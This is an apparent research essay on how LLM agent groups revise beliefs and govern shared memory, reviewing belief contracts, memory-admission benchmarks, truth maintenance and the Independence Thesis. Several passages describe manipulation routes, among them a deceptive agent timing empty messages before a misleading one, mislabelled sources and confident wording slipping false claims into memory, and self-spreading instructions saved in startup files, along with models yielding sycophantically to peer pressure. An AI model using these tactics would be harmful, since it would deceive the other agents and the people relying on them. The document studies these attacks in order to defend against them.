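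In one simulation, 20 agents discussed a yes-or-no question for ten rounds without evidence. When every agent heard all the others, averaged their views and then made the result more extreme, all 20 ended at least 90 per cent confident in the wrong answer in 48.8 per cent of runs. This never happened when the agents used contracts. The comparison favours the contracts, because Alqithami built the growth in confidence into the rival method. The contracts also left every agent with its starting answer, which had an even chance of being wrong.

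If the triggers and formulas depend only on tokens, two discussions that deliver the same tokens in the same rounds leave each agent with the same credences, regardless of how the messages are worded, who sends them or how many agents agree with them. The guarantees about messages without evidence still hold if the router sometimes fails to recognise a valid token, but corrections take longer. If it misses a token 80 per cent of the time and the token keeps arriving, the correction takes about five rounds on average.

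None of these guarantees requires the fallback to pull credences towards 0.5. A fallback that leaves credences unchanged also meets the conditions, and it prevented false cascades just as well in Alqithami's simulations. The pull can also do harm. An agent that starts at 0.99 on good evidence and then hears ten rounds of empty talk ends at 0.67. A single mislabelled token would then take it to 0.34, whereas without the talk it would have fallen only to 0.96. An agent that wanted to mislead the group could therefore send empty messages first and its one bad passage afterwards. The pull may make sense when starting credences have no basis, but leaving credences unchanged seems the safer default.

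### Tests with language models

Alqithami applied the scheme to KAIROS, the quiz in which Song and colleagues gave models scripted answers from peers. On 3,000 questions, GPT-4o was right 72.4 per cent of the time alone and 69.8 per cent after seeing the peers' answers and reflecting. The peers offered no checkable evidence, so the contract kept every original answer and accuracy returned to 72.4 per cent.

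That result follows from the rule and is not evidence of better reasoning. The contract blocked 697 changes, of which 327 would have been harmful, 249 helpful and 121 from one wrong answer to another. It raised accuracy overall because the scripted peers prompted more harmful changes than helpful ones. With more reliable peers, the same rule would have lowered accuracy.

A second test allowed evidence. A small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, had to say whether research supported each of 200 scientific claims from the SciFact dataset, contradicted it or gave too little information. In some conditions, the model received passages from research abstracts, messages from an apparent majority that opposed its first answer, or both.

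For the contract, Alqithami took the answer the model gave after seeing both the passages and the majority's messages. The router accepted this answer only if a separate checking model had given a retrieved passage the same label as the answer, and the answer cited that passage's document. Otherwise the router kept the answer the model had given alone.

| Condition | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Model alone | 49.0 |
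| Majority messages, no passages | 23.5 |
| Passages, no messages | 61.5 |
| Passages and majority messages | 33.5 |
| The same, accepted if the answer cites any retrieved document | 33.5 |
| Contract | 53.0 |
| Contract, but falling back on the majority-influenced answer | 29.5 |

The contract reversed much of the accuracy loss caused by the majority's messages, raising accuracy from 33.5 to 53.0 per cent. Most of this gain came from the fallback to the original answer, which the router used for 149 of the 200 claims. When Alqithami changed the fallback to the answer given under majority pressure, accuracy fell to 29.5 per cent.

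The evidence that the contract improved on the model's own first answers is much weaker. The contract changed 20 answers from wrong to right, 12 from right to wrong and four from one wrong answer to another. The gain of four percentage points has a 95 per cent interval from a loss of 1.5 points to a gain of 9.5, so it could easily be due to chance.

Plain retrieval did better than the contract. If an agent can answer from the documents before it reads its peers' messages, that seems better than letting the messages influence its answer and then filtering it. Contracts make more sense where agents have to read one another's messages to do their work.

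The test also put the contract at some disadvantage. The checking model's labels were right only half the time, and no setting had reached Alqithami's target of 80 per cent on the training data. The contract could never switch an answer to "not enough information", which was correct for 77 of the claims. A better checker would probably help, but this experiment can't show by how much. It used one small model, and all three majority messages came from a single call to that model. Some of them mentioned studies without giving a source, so the test doesn't isolate the effect of the majority's numbers.

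### The argument for contracts

The case for such contracts can be set out as follows:

- Agents treat agreement, confidence and status as evidence, although these have no bearing on the question itself.
- Software can check whether something is real evidence.
- An agent should change its mind only when it receives new evidence.
- An agent that assesses a challenge after hearing it tends to find reasons to give way, so someone must fix the rules beforehand.
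- A router should therefore hold the agents' beliefs and refuse any change that doesn't cite checked evidence under a rule fixed beforehand.

Each premise has something to it, but none is true without qualification.

### Reports from other agents

Another agent's report can be evidence, so the claim that agreement has no bearing on the question is too strong. Under the contract, the agent's credence in "approved" fell only from 0.6 to 0.59 in round 1. Suppose each of the four peers is right 80 per cent of the time. If they had checked independently, the agent's credence should have fallen to about 0.006. Even if all four had repeated one report, it should have fallen to about 0.27.

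A contract can accept such reports if the operator turns them into tokens. A signed record might show how often an agent has been right on similar questions and which source it used this time, and a trigger could then permit an update of a suitable size. Alqithami recommends this for identity and reputation, so that they count only after a check. This approach requires someone to measure the agents' accuracy and track their sources. Without those records, the contract rejects good reports along with bad ones.

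### Valid tokens that mislead

Software can check where a passage came from much more easily than what it means. In the SciFact test, the rule that required only a citation to a retrieved document accepted 196 answers, of which 132 were wrong. Asking agents to cite sources is therefore a weak safeguard if nobody checks that the source supports the answer.

One remedy is to use several checkers, although copies of one model may all accept the same mislabelled passage. A contract can also require several tokens before a belief can change. Alqithami simulated 25 agents, most of which started with the wrong answer, and gave the group five tokens that each had a 20 per cent chance of being mislabelled. When these errors were independent, accuracy was 91.5 per cent if the contract required one or three matching tokens, but 51.1 per cent if it required all five, because one wrong label was enough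 to block the change. When all five labels were right or wrong together, accuracy was 84.0 per cent whatever the requirement.

A program that counted the labels without using a contract did exactly as well as the contracts that required one or three tokens. The simulation shows that contracts can let useful evidence through, but it provides no evidence that the gate itself made the agents more accurate.

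Honest labels don't prevent selective reporting. An agent that finds five relevant passages can forward only the two that support its view, and both will be valid. Alqithami suggests requiring searches for opposing evidence and recording the results, but has not tested this.

### Arguments without new evidence

The premise that only new evidence should change a belief is the hardest to defend, because a good argument can justify a change without any new observation. *BeliefShift* (2026), a benchmark about how beliefs change over many conversations, similarly contrasts rational revision, which external evidence causes, with drift that has no basis in new information.

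Suppose an agent has tried the formula n² + n + 41 with every whole number from 0 to 39, found a prime each time, and concluded that the formula always gives a prime. Another agent points out that 40 gives 1,681, which is 41 × 41. This correction contains no new observation about the world, and the first agent could have worked it out itself, but it should still give up its conclusion. If the contract recognised only retrieved documents, the router would not count the correction as a reason to revise.

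AGM and standard Bayesian updating have trouble with this case too, because they assume a reasoner that already accepts every logical consequence of its beliefs and so has nothing to learn from a proof. Language models often do learn from proofs. In El and colleagues' experiments, discussing mathematics problems changed more majorities from wrong to right than from right to wrong. A contract with no way to admit arguments would have kept every answer the same.

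The natural fix is to count a checker's verdict as a token. The agent writes its argument in a form that a program can test, such as a calculation, a failing software test or a proof in a formal language. The checker runs it and signs a record of the input, the result and its own version. A trigger fixed in advance specifies which checkers count and what their verdicts permit. In the example, the program only has to evaluate the formula at 40 and multiply 41 by 41.

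This widens the meaning of "evidence" to include anything that an approved checker has passed, which has drawbacks. Translating an argument into a formal proof takes work, and a mistake in translation can produce a correct proof of the wrong statement. A formal proof also establishes its conclusion only if its premises are true. Many arguments about law, medicine or the reliability of a source have no formal version. For those, the checker would have to be another language model, and its verdict would be one more agent's opinion, only signed. A bad argument could then get past the router by persuading the checker.

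Suppose an agent reasons fallaciously that every approved pump has a blue label, this pump has a blue label, and so this pump is approved. A colleague replies that unapproved pumps may have blue labels too. The reply neither supports nor contradicts approval, but it removes the agent's reason for believing in it. A trigger that recognises only support and contradiction can't handle this, so the contract needs another that cancels an earlier update. If a checker rejected the passage from round 3 of the pump example, the router could use the certificates to find the change that passage had justified and restore the credence of 0.26.

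*Belief Engine* (Yang, Flechtner and colleagues, 2026) is more permissive and admits arguments directly. A language model extracts the claims from each message, and either that model or a separate classifier scores each claim's strength from 0 to 1. A program outside the agent then updates the agent's belief. At the highest setting for openness to new arguments, an argument of strength 0.8 multiplies or divides the odds by 1.8. If the program finds two similar arguments for the same side, it counts only the stronger one.

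At a credence of 0.59, one such argument against approval would make "not approved" the leading hypothesis. This would have let the agents benefit from a good objection in round 1 of the pump example. But the classifier learned from people's ratings of argument quality, so it may reward a claim for sounding convincing. Yang and colleagues designed the system to simulate debates and tested it against changes in people's opinions, which doesn't show whether its updates lead towards the truth. For a group that has to get answers right, it seems better to use formal checkers wherever they exist, and to let an unchecked argument prompt a new search or a second calculation without changing the credence directly.

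### Fixing the rules beforehand

The best evidence for fixing rules in advance comes from a related method. *Thinking-in-Bets at Test Time Reduces Sycophantic Revisions in LLM Agents* (Bui, 2026) had models write down their main claims, the checks behind them and their confidence in them. In one test, five Gemini models received mistaken criticism of 15 finished reports and calculations that were sound, and valid criticism of five that were flawed.

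| When the model wrote its record | Sound drafts spoiled (%) | Flawed drafts fixed (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 54.7 | 96 |
| After reading the criticism | 45.3 | 96 |
| Before reading the criticism | 12.0 | 92 |

A record written after the criticism helped very little, apparently because the models adopted the critic's view while writing it. The difference between 96 and 92 per cent amounts to one draft. In another of Bui's tests, telling models to be stubborn worked less well, because stronger instructions made them reject more of the valid hints along with the mistaken ones.

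These results support the premise about timing, though they concern criticism from users, not from other agents. Bui's procedure also differs slightly from a contract, which fixes general rules for what may change an assessment and requires the agent to follow them even when they turn out to be bad. Bui's models recorded their assessment of a particular piece of work and then used their own judgement about the criticism.

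Early records also have drawbacks. Smaller models that wrote them halfway through a coding task, before any tests had run, sometimes held on to unfinished work. Occasionally a model copied a user's mistaken complaint into a later record as though the model had verified it. A router could prevent that error by requiring a token for the check.

People who write rules in advance also can't foresee every case. According to a talk abstract on the conference site MathPsych, preregistration can restrict researchers too much when their data contain unexpected patterns. Suppose the register shows that the pump is approved for cold water only. If the contract's hypotheses are "approved" and "not approved", no permitted update can express this. Alqithami suggests a low-priority trigger for valid tokens that fit no other rule, which would leave the credences unchanged or make them more cautious. The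 scheme doesn't cover adding a hypothesis, so somebody has to write a new contract to do that.

The abstract mentions analysis blinding as a looser alternative, in which researchers choose their analysis without seeing key parts of the data. Similarly, when a surprising document arrives, one agent in a group could decide how much weight that kind of document deserves before seeing what it says or which answer the others prefer. This would allow for surprises while keeping the majority from influencing the choice, but it is untested.

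### Allowed changes and correct changes

A contract can let a reasoner reject a new sentence that AGM's success postulate would require it to accept. It specifies when a belief may change, but unlike Bayes' rule, it lets its designer choose almost any formula for the size of the change.

A contract can make beliefs less accurate if its formula overstates how reliable the evidence is. For a yes-or-no question, multiplying or dividing the odds by four is right for labels that are correct 80 per cent of the time, provided their errors are independent. When Alqithami made the simulated labels correct only half the time, they carried no information, but the contract kept using the same factor. The agents' average squared error was 0.439 with contracts that required three tokens, compared with 0.379 without communication, even though every accepted change had valid tokens and a proper certificate.

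Software can also check the formula, at least in part. Reservoir's *reviser*, a package for the proof-checking language Lean, accepts a proposed rule for revising beliefs only with proofs that the rule satisfies the AGM postulates. A group could use a proof checker to approve the update rule and a router to approve the evidence. But philosophers still dispute which principles a good rule should satisfy, and *Belief revision revised* (Pearson, 2025) offers a new counterexample to one of them. Nor does any set of postulates determine whether a passage from the register should lead the water company to divide the odds by four or by forty. For that, the company needs a record of how often such passages have turned out to be right.

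## What may enter and stay in a shared memory

A contract controls what one agent believes. But once that agent writes a belief to shared memory, other agents can build on it without seeing the evidence. The group therefore also needs rules for what may enter the memory and when to remove an entry.

### How an entry gains false support

In the water company's memory, "Approved for drinking water" began as one agent's misreading. Suppose a maintenance agent reads that line and writes, "The approved pump needs a new seal every year." A third agent reads both lines while drafting a safety report and adds, "The pump meets the drinking-water rules." Anyone who searches the memory then finds three entries that imply approval, and they don't look like copies because each is about something different. Treating them as separate evidence is double counting again, since all three rest on the same misreading,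 but it is harder to notice than in a conversation because the entries may be weeks apart.

Li and colleagues measured how much of what agents say comes from reading a shared memory. They ran teams with a memory that accepted every entry, then ran them again without letting the agents read it. Claude Opus 5 agents made 8.3 claims per run when they could read the memory and 2.2 when they couldn't, so about three quarters of their claims resulted from reading it. Yet the number of false entries over 60 runs barely changed, from 28 to 27. Reading claims, restating them and writing them back to the memory mostly added agreement with false claims already in the agents' documents.

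That result doesn't show that the loop is harmless. Extra agreement doesn't affect what enters a memory that admits everything, but it might cause a rule that counts supporters to admit more false claims. Li and colleagues did not test this.

### Four decisions about a claim

When an agent proposes a claim for the memory, an admission rule can respond in four ways:

- Admit it. The claim goes into the memory.
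- Ask for evidence. The claim stays out until better support arrives.
- Keep it private. The claim stays out, but the agent that proposed it can still use it in its own work.
- Abstain. The rule reaches no verdict, for instance because two sources contradict each other.

Only the first decision changes the shared memory. An agent reading the memory can't tell the other three apart, but each calls for different work. Asking for evidence about the old pump certificate would send someone to check the model number. Keeping a claim private suits a hunch that helps one agent decide where to search. If the manufacturer and the official register disagree, abstaining at least avoids storing one side's claim as settled.

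### The Correlated Promotion Benchmark

Li and colleagues built the Correlated Promotion Benchmark to compare admission rules in live teams of agents ("promotion" is their word for admitting a claim). The agents receive documents over six rounds, while a program logs everything they write to and read from the memory. The scenarios are fictional, so the researchers know which claims are true and which documents are copies. In one scenario, one agent reads that a county board has appointed Petra Kyle as its head, and another reads that the board has appointed Maro Dain. Two rounds later, a third agent receives a register document that confirms Kyle's appointment. At the end, a model answers a question using only the memory.

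The benchmark ran eight rules in 100 scenarios with each of four models: Qwen3.5-9B, Gemma-3-12B, Llama-3.1-8B and Claude Opus 5. One rule admitted nothing and another admitted everything. Majority voting admitted a claim if it cited a supporting source and nothing visible contradicted it. Three rules discounted copied sources, and because they behaved almost identically, the table shows only the one that required two independent sources. Another rule left the decision to a language model. The source-type gate admitted a claim only if it had recent support from an authoritative type of source, such as a register document, and no contradiction.

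The table gives the range across the four models, in per cent. The last column covers only scenarios that contained a true answer.

| Rule | False claims admitted | True claims admitted | False answers | True answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Admit nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Admit everything | 100 | 100 | 32–47 | 65–77 |
| Majority vote | 11–100 | 10–96 | 34–45 | 62–77 |
| Language-model judge | 32–100 | 32–100 | 19–45 | 40–78 |
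| Two independent sources | 12–31 | 5–13 | 11–18 | 17 |
| Source-type gate | 12–16 | 13–48 | 6–9 | 58–65 |

The source-type gate did best, cutting false answers to between 6 and 9 per cent. The other rules that still answered most questions left them at 22 to 47 per cent. Claude Opus 5, used as a judge, cut false answers to 19 per cent but gave the true answer in only 40 per cent of the scenarios that had one.

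A shared memory can reject most false claims and still lead to many false answers. With Llama agents, majority voting rejected 89 per cent of false claims, but 45 per cent of the final answers were false, almost as many as when the memory admitted everything. The agents kept restating the same falsehoods, and a single admitted copy was enough to mislead the memory's reader.

When no other entry contradicted a false one, the answering model almost always repeated it. Its instructions described the entries as vetted and told it to use nothing else, so this result measures obedience as well as gullibility. An agent with a search tool might do better, but agents often consult a memory to avoid searching again, and they would then rely on the entries much as this model did.

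Answers were much better when the memory also held a true entry beside the false one. Only 15 per cent gave the false value alone, and another 29 per cent gave both values. With three or more false entries beside a true one, the share giving only a false value rose to 42 per cent, though this is based on just 24 answers. All these cases came from scenarios like the one about Petra Kyle, in which a later document confirmed the truth. The results still suggest that a group should be slow to remove contradictions from its memory.

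Li and colleagues also tried a published safeguard called A-MemGuard, which checks whether a claim is consistent with its sources and with existing entries. With three of the four models, it rejected at most 1 per cent of false claims, because those claims came with supporting documents. Such a check can catch an agent that misreports a document but can't help much when the document itself is wrong.

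### Why independence rules rejected true claims

The rule against copying, which required two independent sources, admitted 5 to 13 per cent of true claims and 12 to 31 per cent of false ones.

Most true claims in the benchmark had only one source, as most do in ordinary work. In the 60 basic scenarios, the rule admitted no claims, true or false. Some of these scenarios gave a second agent a corroborating document, but the rule depended on the sources cited for each claim, and an agent would normally cite only the document it had received. The agents also could not search for a second source.

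The false claims that got in came from scenarios that gave one agent a false document and a copy of it. The rule rejected every word-for-word copy. When the copy was a paraphrase, the rule admitted the false claim 72 per cent of the time, because its text filter usually counted the paraphrase as a second source.

The mix of scenarios also exaggerated the problem. Twenty scenarios paired a false claim with a paraphrased copy, while only ten paired a true claim with an independent second source. In a further test, Li and colleagues compared true and false claims that had the same kind of second source, and found that the rule slightly favoured true ones. It rejected all claims with word-for-word copies. When the second source was a paraphrased copy, it admitted all true claims and 72 per cent of false ones. When the second source was independent, it admitted all true claims and 90 per cent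 of false ones.

Better detection of copies would not solve the whole problem. Li and colleagues gave the rule a correct list of the copied documents, which no real rule would have. The rule then rejected the paraphrases, but it still admitted 95 per cent of false claims with an independent second source, compared with 90 per cent of true ones. Two independent sources can both be wrong, and a claim found in only one register document can be true.

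### When the source label is wrong

The source-type gate depends on the label attached to a document. It kept out a false claim every time the claim came with a paraphrased copy labelled as web text, but when the same kind of copy was labelled as a register document, 70 per cent of the final answers were false.

In the pump case, an agent could mistakenly save the manufacturer's page under the heading "official register". The gate would then admit the old certificate, and later agents would have even more reason to trust it. If agents choose the labels themselves, someone has to check each label like any other claim. It would be safer for the program that fetches a document to set the label from the document's address or signature, much as a belief contract relies on signed evidence tokens. This wouldn't help if the register itself were wrong.

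The gate also benefited from scenarios in which an authoritative document confirmed the truth. In scenarios without one, it gave no true answers. A group that works on rumours, early research or customer complaints would often have no such document.

A trained rule might use the available information better than any of these fixed rules. In a separate offline test with 400 cases, simple statistical models trained on earlier cases chose the benchmark's preferred decision about 65 per cent of the time, compared with 37 per cent for the best fixed rule. But the preferred decision required two independent sources, so the result doesn't show that trained rules are better at finding the truth.

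### Sending doubtful claims to a person

In *When Not to Write Memory*, Qi, Xu and Li (2026) treat repeated observations as correlated evidence. Their method, GovMem, collects similar observations from the records of agents' work and groups those that share a prompt, a tool, a document or an earlier event, so that they don't count as independent evidence. It then looks for contrary evidence and checks where the claim applies, since a lesson about one version of a program may be false for the next. Finally, it admits the claim to the shared memory, rejects it or, in many cases, asks a person to decide.

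In synthetic tests, 59.7 per cent of the claims admitted on frequency alone should have stayed out. GovMem reduced this share to 4.0 per cent and still admitted 96 per cent of the good claims. It sent about 15 per cent of all claims to review.

Real records were harder to judge. Qi and colleagues had people label 120 possible memories from their own project. A rule that checked sources and scope, but not dependence, admitted 105 of them, 37.1 per cent wrongly. GovMem admitted 31, only one of them wrongly, but it left 83 for a person to read and admitted only 45 per cent of the good memories without review.

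A much simpler rule did nearly as well on safety. It sent every claim without independent evidence to review and applied the ordinary checks to the rest. Its error rate was 3.3 per cent, compared with GovMem's 3.2, but it needed only 59 reviews and admitted 88 per cent of the good claims. GovMem's more detailed analysis may produce a more useful record, but these figures give little reason to use it.

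The Correlated Promotion Benchmark included a version of this simple rule, and it did about as badly as the other independence rules. This is probably because the benchmark had no reviewers, so a true claim sent for review never came back. A group without reviewers should not expect the results that Qi and colleagues got with them.

They also examined 133 important-looking candidates from public records of coding agents. After discussion, the reviewers found none that was safe to admit automatically, even among the 11 that had passed the method's verification step. Those 11 were things like standard program output, file listings and notes on a single bug. The reviewers had initially agreed on only 59 per cent of the labels, mostly because they differed over whether to reject a bad candidate or review it again. For coding agents, at least, leaving things out of long-term memory seems a sensible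 default.

### Storing credences and reliability

A memory can store how likely a claim is to be true instead of simply accepting or rejecting it. *When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?* (Singh, 2026) tests a memory that stores a credence for each possible value, such as each employer a person might have, and updates it by Bayes' rule. On 385 questions about ordinary conversations, this worked no better than keeping the newest value. The conversations rarely contained conflicting statements, and the memory had no information about which statements to trust.

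Singh then wrote 60 scenarios with false or outdated statements and had a language model estimate each statement's reliability from its wording. "Confirmed" raised the estimate and "I think" lowered it. In four of the five types of scenario, the memory was right every time, compared with 67 per cent for keeping the newest value and 90 per cent for a model that read all the statements. In the fifth type, the true statement sounded hesitant and the false one confident, and the memory was always wrong. The results show that updating helps when evidence conflicts and the group has a good signal of reliability. Singh made confident wording a good signal in most of the scenarios, so the results don't show that it is one elsewhere.

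Anyone who wants to mislead the group can write confidently. Singh's model gave confidently worded false claims an average reliability of 0.96. Singh therefore capped each report's reliability at a level that depends on its source. Fifty false reports from a source with a cap of 0.2 failed to overturn a belief based on four trusted reports, whereas ten were enough to overturn a majority vote.

Under the formula, a report with a reliability of 0.2 divides the odds of its own claim by four when there are two possible values. Fifty such reports therefore make the opposite claim far more likely. This is right if the source is usually wrong, but a report from a source that knows nothing should leave the odds unchanged. Distrusting a source can also reduce accuracy when its reports are true. When Singh sent true corrections through a source with a cap of 0.3, accuracy on the conflicting scenarios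 fell from 100 to 54 per cent.

The cap also failed completely when a trusted tool passed on the false claim, because the claim then took on the tool's higher rating. The cap worked only if the claim kept the rating of its original source.

*MAP-Graph* (Wang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes a memory in which every entry, including a summary, records the entries and documents it came from. Normally, an agent may read a summary only if it may read all of the summary's sources, and an untrustworthy source lowers the summary's trust score. If someone withdraws a source, the memory marks the affected entries but keeps them so that people can trace what happened.

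An entry needs a trust score of at least 0.30 to be used for answering a question, 0.60 for most actions and 0.85 for high-risk ones. The line about the pump might be good enough for telling a colleague what the manufacturer claims, but not for placing an order. On 2,700 synthetic tasks, this memory had a success rate of 95 per cent but chose the exact intended response only 73 per cent of the time, because stopping an action in the wrong way often still counted as a success. The tasks came with trust and risk labels, which a working group of agents would have to produce itself.

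### Truth maintenance

None of the rules in the Correlated Promotion Benchmark removed an entry, although the software allowed it. All 1,695 false claims that the rules admitted therefore stayed in memory until the end.

AI researchers developed truth maintenance systems for this problem decades ago. In the kind that Jon Doyle described in 1979, a program stores each belief with its justifications, which are the other beliefs that support it. A belief is "in" if at least one of its justifications still holds, and "out" if none does. Here is an example with three steps:

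1. A signing key is valid.
2. An AI model passes verification, because the valid key signed it.
3. A software library passes verification, because it uses that model.

If the owner revokes the key, belief 1 goes out. Belief 2 then loses its only justification and goes out, followed by belief 3. If a separate audit also supported the library without relying on the model, belief 3 would stay in. The program keeps beliefs that are out, along with their justifications, so if the revocation was a mistake, it can restore all three without repeating any checks.

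Johan de Kleer's version, published in 1986, stores each belief with the sets of assumptions that are enough to support it. The belief about the library would have two sets of one assumption each, "the key is valid" and "the audit is sound". A program can then determine immediately that the belief would still be supported without the assumption about the key. This is useful when agents work from different assumptions, but the number of sets can grow very quickly.

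Both systems implement the foundations theory of belief. They also avoid the recovery postulate's problem with Cleopatra's children. A reliable report that she had a child would not restore the beliefs that she had a son and a daughter, because the novel was the only justification for them.

A belief that goes out may still be true. An agent that loses its reason to think the library passes its tests has not learned that the library fails them, so it should check again. In AGM terms, dropping a belief without adopting its negation is contraction, not revision.

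### Recording what each verdict rests on

Doyle's approach needs a record of every justification. A program that draws formal inferences can keep one automatically, but language-model agents get their reasons from chat messages and pasted documents. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Memories That Outlive Their Reasons*, tested whether a language model can extract the record.

In long simulated histories, an assistant checks and publishes software, research or manufactured parts. In one history, the assistant learns in the first session that a library depends on a model and the model on a key, and all three pass. In session 23, the user mentions that someone has revoked the key. In session 29, the user asks to publish the library. The memory retrieves the old verdict that the library passed, which was true at the time but doesn't mention the key.

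In their system, Tether, the model that writes the memory also records the exact versions each verdict depends on. Whenever an agent reads a verdict, a program traces these dependencies through the whole memory. If any of them has failed, the agent sees the verdict marked as unsettled and can run the check again. The table shows how often the assistant published an object that should have failed because of something it depended on, and how many checks the assistant ran per object.

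| Memory | Failing objects published (%) | Checks per object |
|---|---|---|
| None, check everything | 0 | 1.00 |
| Facts without dependencies | 61.9 | 0.27 |
| Mem0 | 42.2 | 0.50 |
| A-Mem | 8.9 | 0.86 |
| Graphiti | 8.7 | 0.83 |
| Drop all earlier verdicts after any failure | 0.3 | 0.83 |
| Tether | 0.3 | 0.63 |

Tether used 37 per cent fewer checks than checking everything did. The published systems A-Mem and Graphiti were fairly safe, mainly because the assistant rechecked most objects anyway. Dropping every earlier verdict after a failure was as safe as Tether and needs no record of dependencies, so it is a reasonable choice where checks take little effort.

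Showing the model more of the memory worked much less well than recording dependencies. When the models that wrote and read the plain memory could see all of it, the assistant still published 25 per cent of the failing objects.

In these main tests, the user stated each dependency in the message that asked for the check. Tether's failure rate rose to 9.4 per cent when the dependency arrived in an earlier session, and to 22.1 per cent when it arrived in a later one. Missing links caused almost all of the failures. In these tests, the assistant published 40 of the 81 failing objects with a link missing, but only 1 of the 370 whose links were complete. A weaker model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, missed more links and more news of failures, and published 30 per cent of failing objects even in the easier setting.

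That matters more for groups than for the single assistant in these experiments, because information in a group would normally be separated. One agent may know that the library uses the model, while another runs the check and a third hears about the key. A group could require every agent that submits a verdict to list what the verdict depends on, and reject verdicts without a list. This adds work when a verdict is written, and agents may still leave things out. Wang and colleagues advise checking everything when the links are incomplete and a single failure would be too serious.

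### Conflicts that disappear

A system can withdraw an entry only if it receives information about the problem. Margalit, Cohen-Inger and colleagues (2026), in *Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, use the term "contradiction persistence" for conflicting entries that stay in a memory unresolved, and "provenance collapse" for entries that nobody can trace to a source. In a provenance test, their own commercial memory service traced all 50 entries back through four steps to the right writers.

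The service handled contradictions less well. A filter rejected near-duplicates at once, and a slower program looked for contradictions afterwards. Sometimes the filter rejected a conflicting entry before the program could check it. "The pump is approved" and "The pump is not approved" differ by one word, so a filter of this kind could easily discard the correction as a repeat. The check for contradictions should come first, even though this slows writing to the memory.

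Other conflicts disappear before any agent writes to a memory. In *Multi-Agent Memory Inconsistency*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) planted 73 pairs of conflicting figures in the documents for 11 legal review tasks. For example, two documents might give different revenues for the same company in the same year. The agents had to report anything worrying in the documents. Some agents worked alone, some could delegate to workers, and some had to leave all the reading to workers, all on similar budgets. The table gives the percentage of conflicts across three models.

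| Arrangement | Agents read both figures | Both figures reached the lead | Report flagged the conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 50.2 | 50.2 | 16.2 |
| Optional delegation | 62.8 | 54.8 | 24.2 |
| Required delegation | 68.7 | 24.4 | 13.2 |

When delegation was required, the agents read more but noticed the contradiction less often. The workers collectively read both revenue figures in 301 cases but reported both in only 106 of them. A worker that sees one figure has little reason to mention it, because it looks odd only beside the other. The group's distributed belief contained the contradiction, but no agent could see it.

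When one worker happened to read both figures, groups required to delegate flagged 34.2 per cent of the conflicts, compared with 22.5 per cent for a single agent on the same cases. When different workers read the two figures, the groups flagged 10.0 per cent, compared with 18.9 per cent for the single agent. The experiment also removed the lead agent's access to the documents, among other changes, so it is hard to say how much harm came from splitting the work itself.

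It still seems wise to give workers overlapping documents on tasks where conflicts matter, and to let the lead agent open the originals. Workers could also list important figures with their sources even when nothing looks wrong. That would make reports longer, and Zhang and colleagues have not tested whether it helps.

### Ideas that spread through files

Agents can also save an idea that includes an instruction to pass it on. In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) studied how far such ideas spread along a chain of agents. Each agent exchanged messages with a new one, then lost its conversation and kept only its files. Some ideas survived ten handovers largely intact. Others spread just as well but changed until little of the original message remained.

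In tests with ideas that asked agents to carry out a specific action, agents that had saved the idea in the file loaded at the start of every session passed it on 55 per cent of the time. Agents that had saved it in another file passed it on only 17 per cent of the time, mostly because they never brought it up.

Adding a brief warning about self-spreading ideas to an agent's starting instructions protected it almost completely. Warned agents sometimes persuaded the other agent to remove the idea from its files. Without a warning, susceptibility varied between models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 resisted completely, while GPT-5.4 was about as susceptible as the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Attempts to spread ideas only through posts on a simulated social network failed, and Papadopoulos and colleagues consider the present risk real but limited.

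A rule that admits entries to shared memory based on evidence might not keep out an instruction to copy a text, because an instruction is neither true nor false. Groups probably need a separate rule for instructions, such as letting only the operator change the file that agents load when they start. Agents would then have to save useful lessons elsewhere, where those lessons would be easier to overlook.

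## Whether rational members make a rational group

A shared memory lets every agent see a result as soon as one agent writes it down. This can make a group worse at finding the right answer even when every entry is accurate, because agents that learn the same things at the same time also tend to give up on the same ideas together. Following the rules for a single reasoner doesn't prevent this. The group can settle on the worse of two options even if every agent updates by Bayes' rule and reports its credences honestly.

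### The Independence Thesis

In *The Independence Thesis*, Mayo-Wilson, Zollman and Danks (2011) defend the thesis that rational individuals can form an irrational group and that irrational individuals can form a rational one. If it is true, nobody can find good rules for a group just by finding good rules for its members, or the other way round.

Michael Bishop defended a similar claim, the autonomy thesis, in 2005. It holds that the principles of individual and social rationality, applied to the same evidence, sometimes recommend inconsistent beliefs. Mayo-Wilson and colleagues' version is about how to investigate rather than what to believe.

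In their model, agents repeatedly choose among a few options, such as treatments to give or theories to test. Each option has a fixed average payoff that the agents don't know. Each agent sees its own results and those of its neighbours in a network, and no finite record of results shows for certain which option is best. A method is a rule that turns the results so far into a probability of choosing each option next. A method succeeds if the probability of choosing a best option approaches 1 as the rounds go on. The model has four criteria of rationality:

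- Convergent in isolation: the method succeeds for an agent working alone.
- Convergent in an isolated group: every agent succeeds in a network that uses all the methods in a given set and no others.
- Universally convergent: the method succeeds in any network, whatever the other agents do.
- Group universally convergent: the agents using a given set of methods succeed in any network that includes all of those methods, provided that these agents form a connected chain.

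Both halves of the thesis are true under the first two criteria. An example for the first half is an agent that usually chooses the option with the best results so far, but in round n tries a different one with probability 1/nᵏ, where k is the number of agents whose results it sees, including itself. It seems reasonable to explore less when more evidence is coming in. An agent working alone explores with probability 1/n. Because 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit, it will try every option infinitely often and learn what each is worth.

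Two agents that see each other's results each explore with probability 1/n² in round n. These probabilities have a finite sum, so exploration may stop for good. Suppose there are two options, and in the first ten rounds the better one failed every time while the worse one succeeded at least once. The probability that a given agent never tries the better option again is (1 − 1/11²)(1 − 1/12²)…, which equals 10/11. The probability that neither agent tries it again is (10/11)², or about 0.83.

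In the example for the second half, each agent has a favourite option. It chooses whatever has the best results so far, except that in round n it returns to its favourite with probability 1/n. Alone, this agent never finds a better option, because it starts with its favourite and never tries anything else. But if a network has an agent favouring each option, the one that favours the best option keeps testing it forever. That agent learns the option's value, its neighbours learn it from the results, and the knowledge spreads through the network.

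The first half fails under the two stricter criteria, because a method that succeeds whatever methods the other agents use also succeeds when the others use methods like it. The second half still holds, and the agents with favourites are again the example.

Many sensible methods don't meet the stricter standard. In one, an agent chooses each option with probability proportional to the total payoff it has seen from that option, which works well when the agent learns alone. Suppose every payoff is between 1 and 2, and the agent has seven neighbours that always choose a bad option. They add at least 7 to that option's total in every round. If the agent and two other neighbours choose something else, they add at most 6 to the other totals, so the agent keeps choosing the bad option more than half the time.

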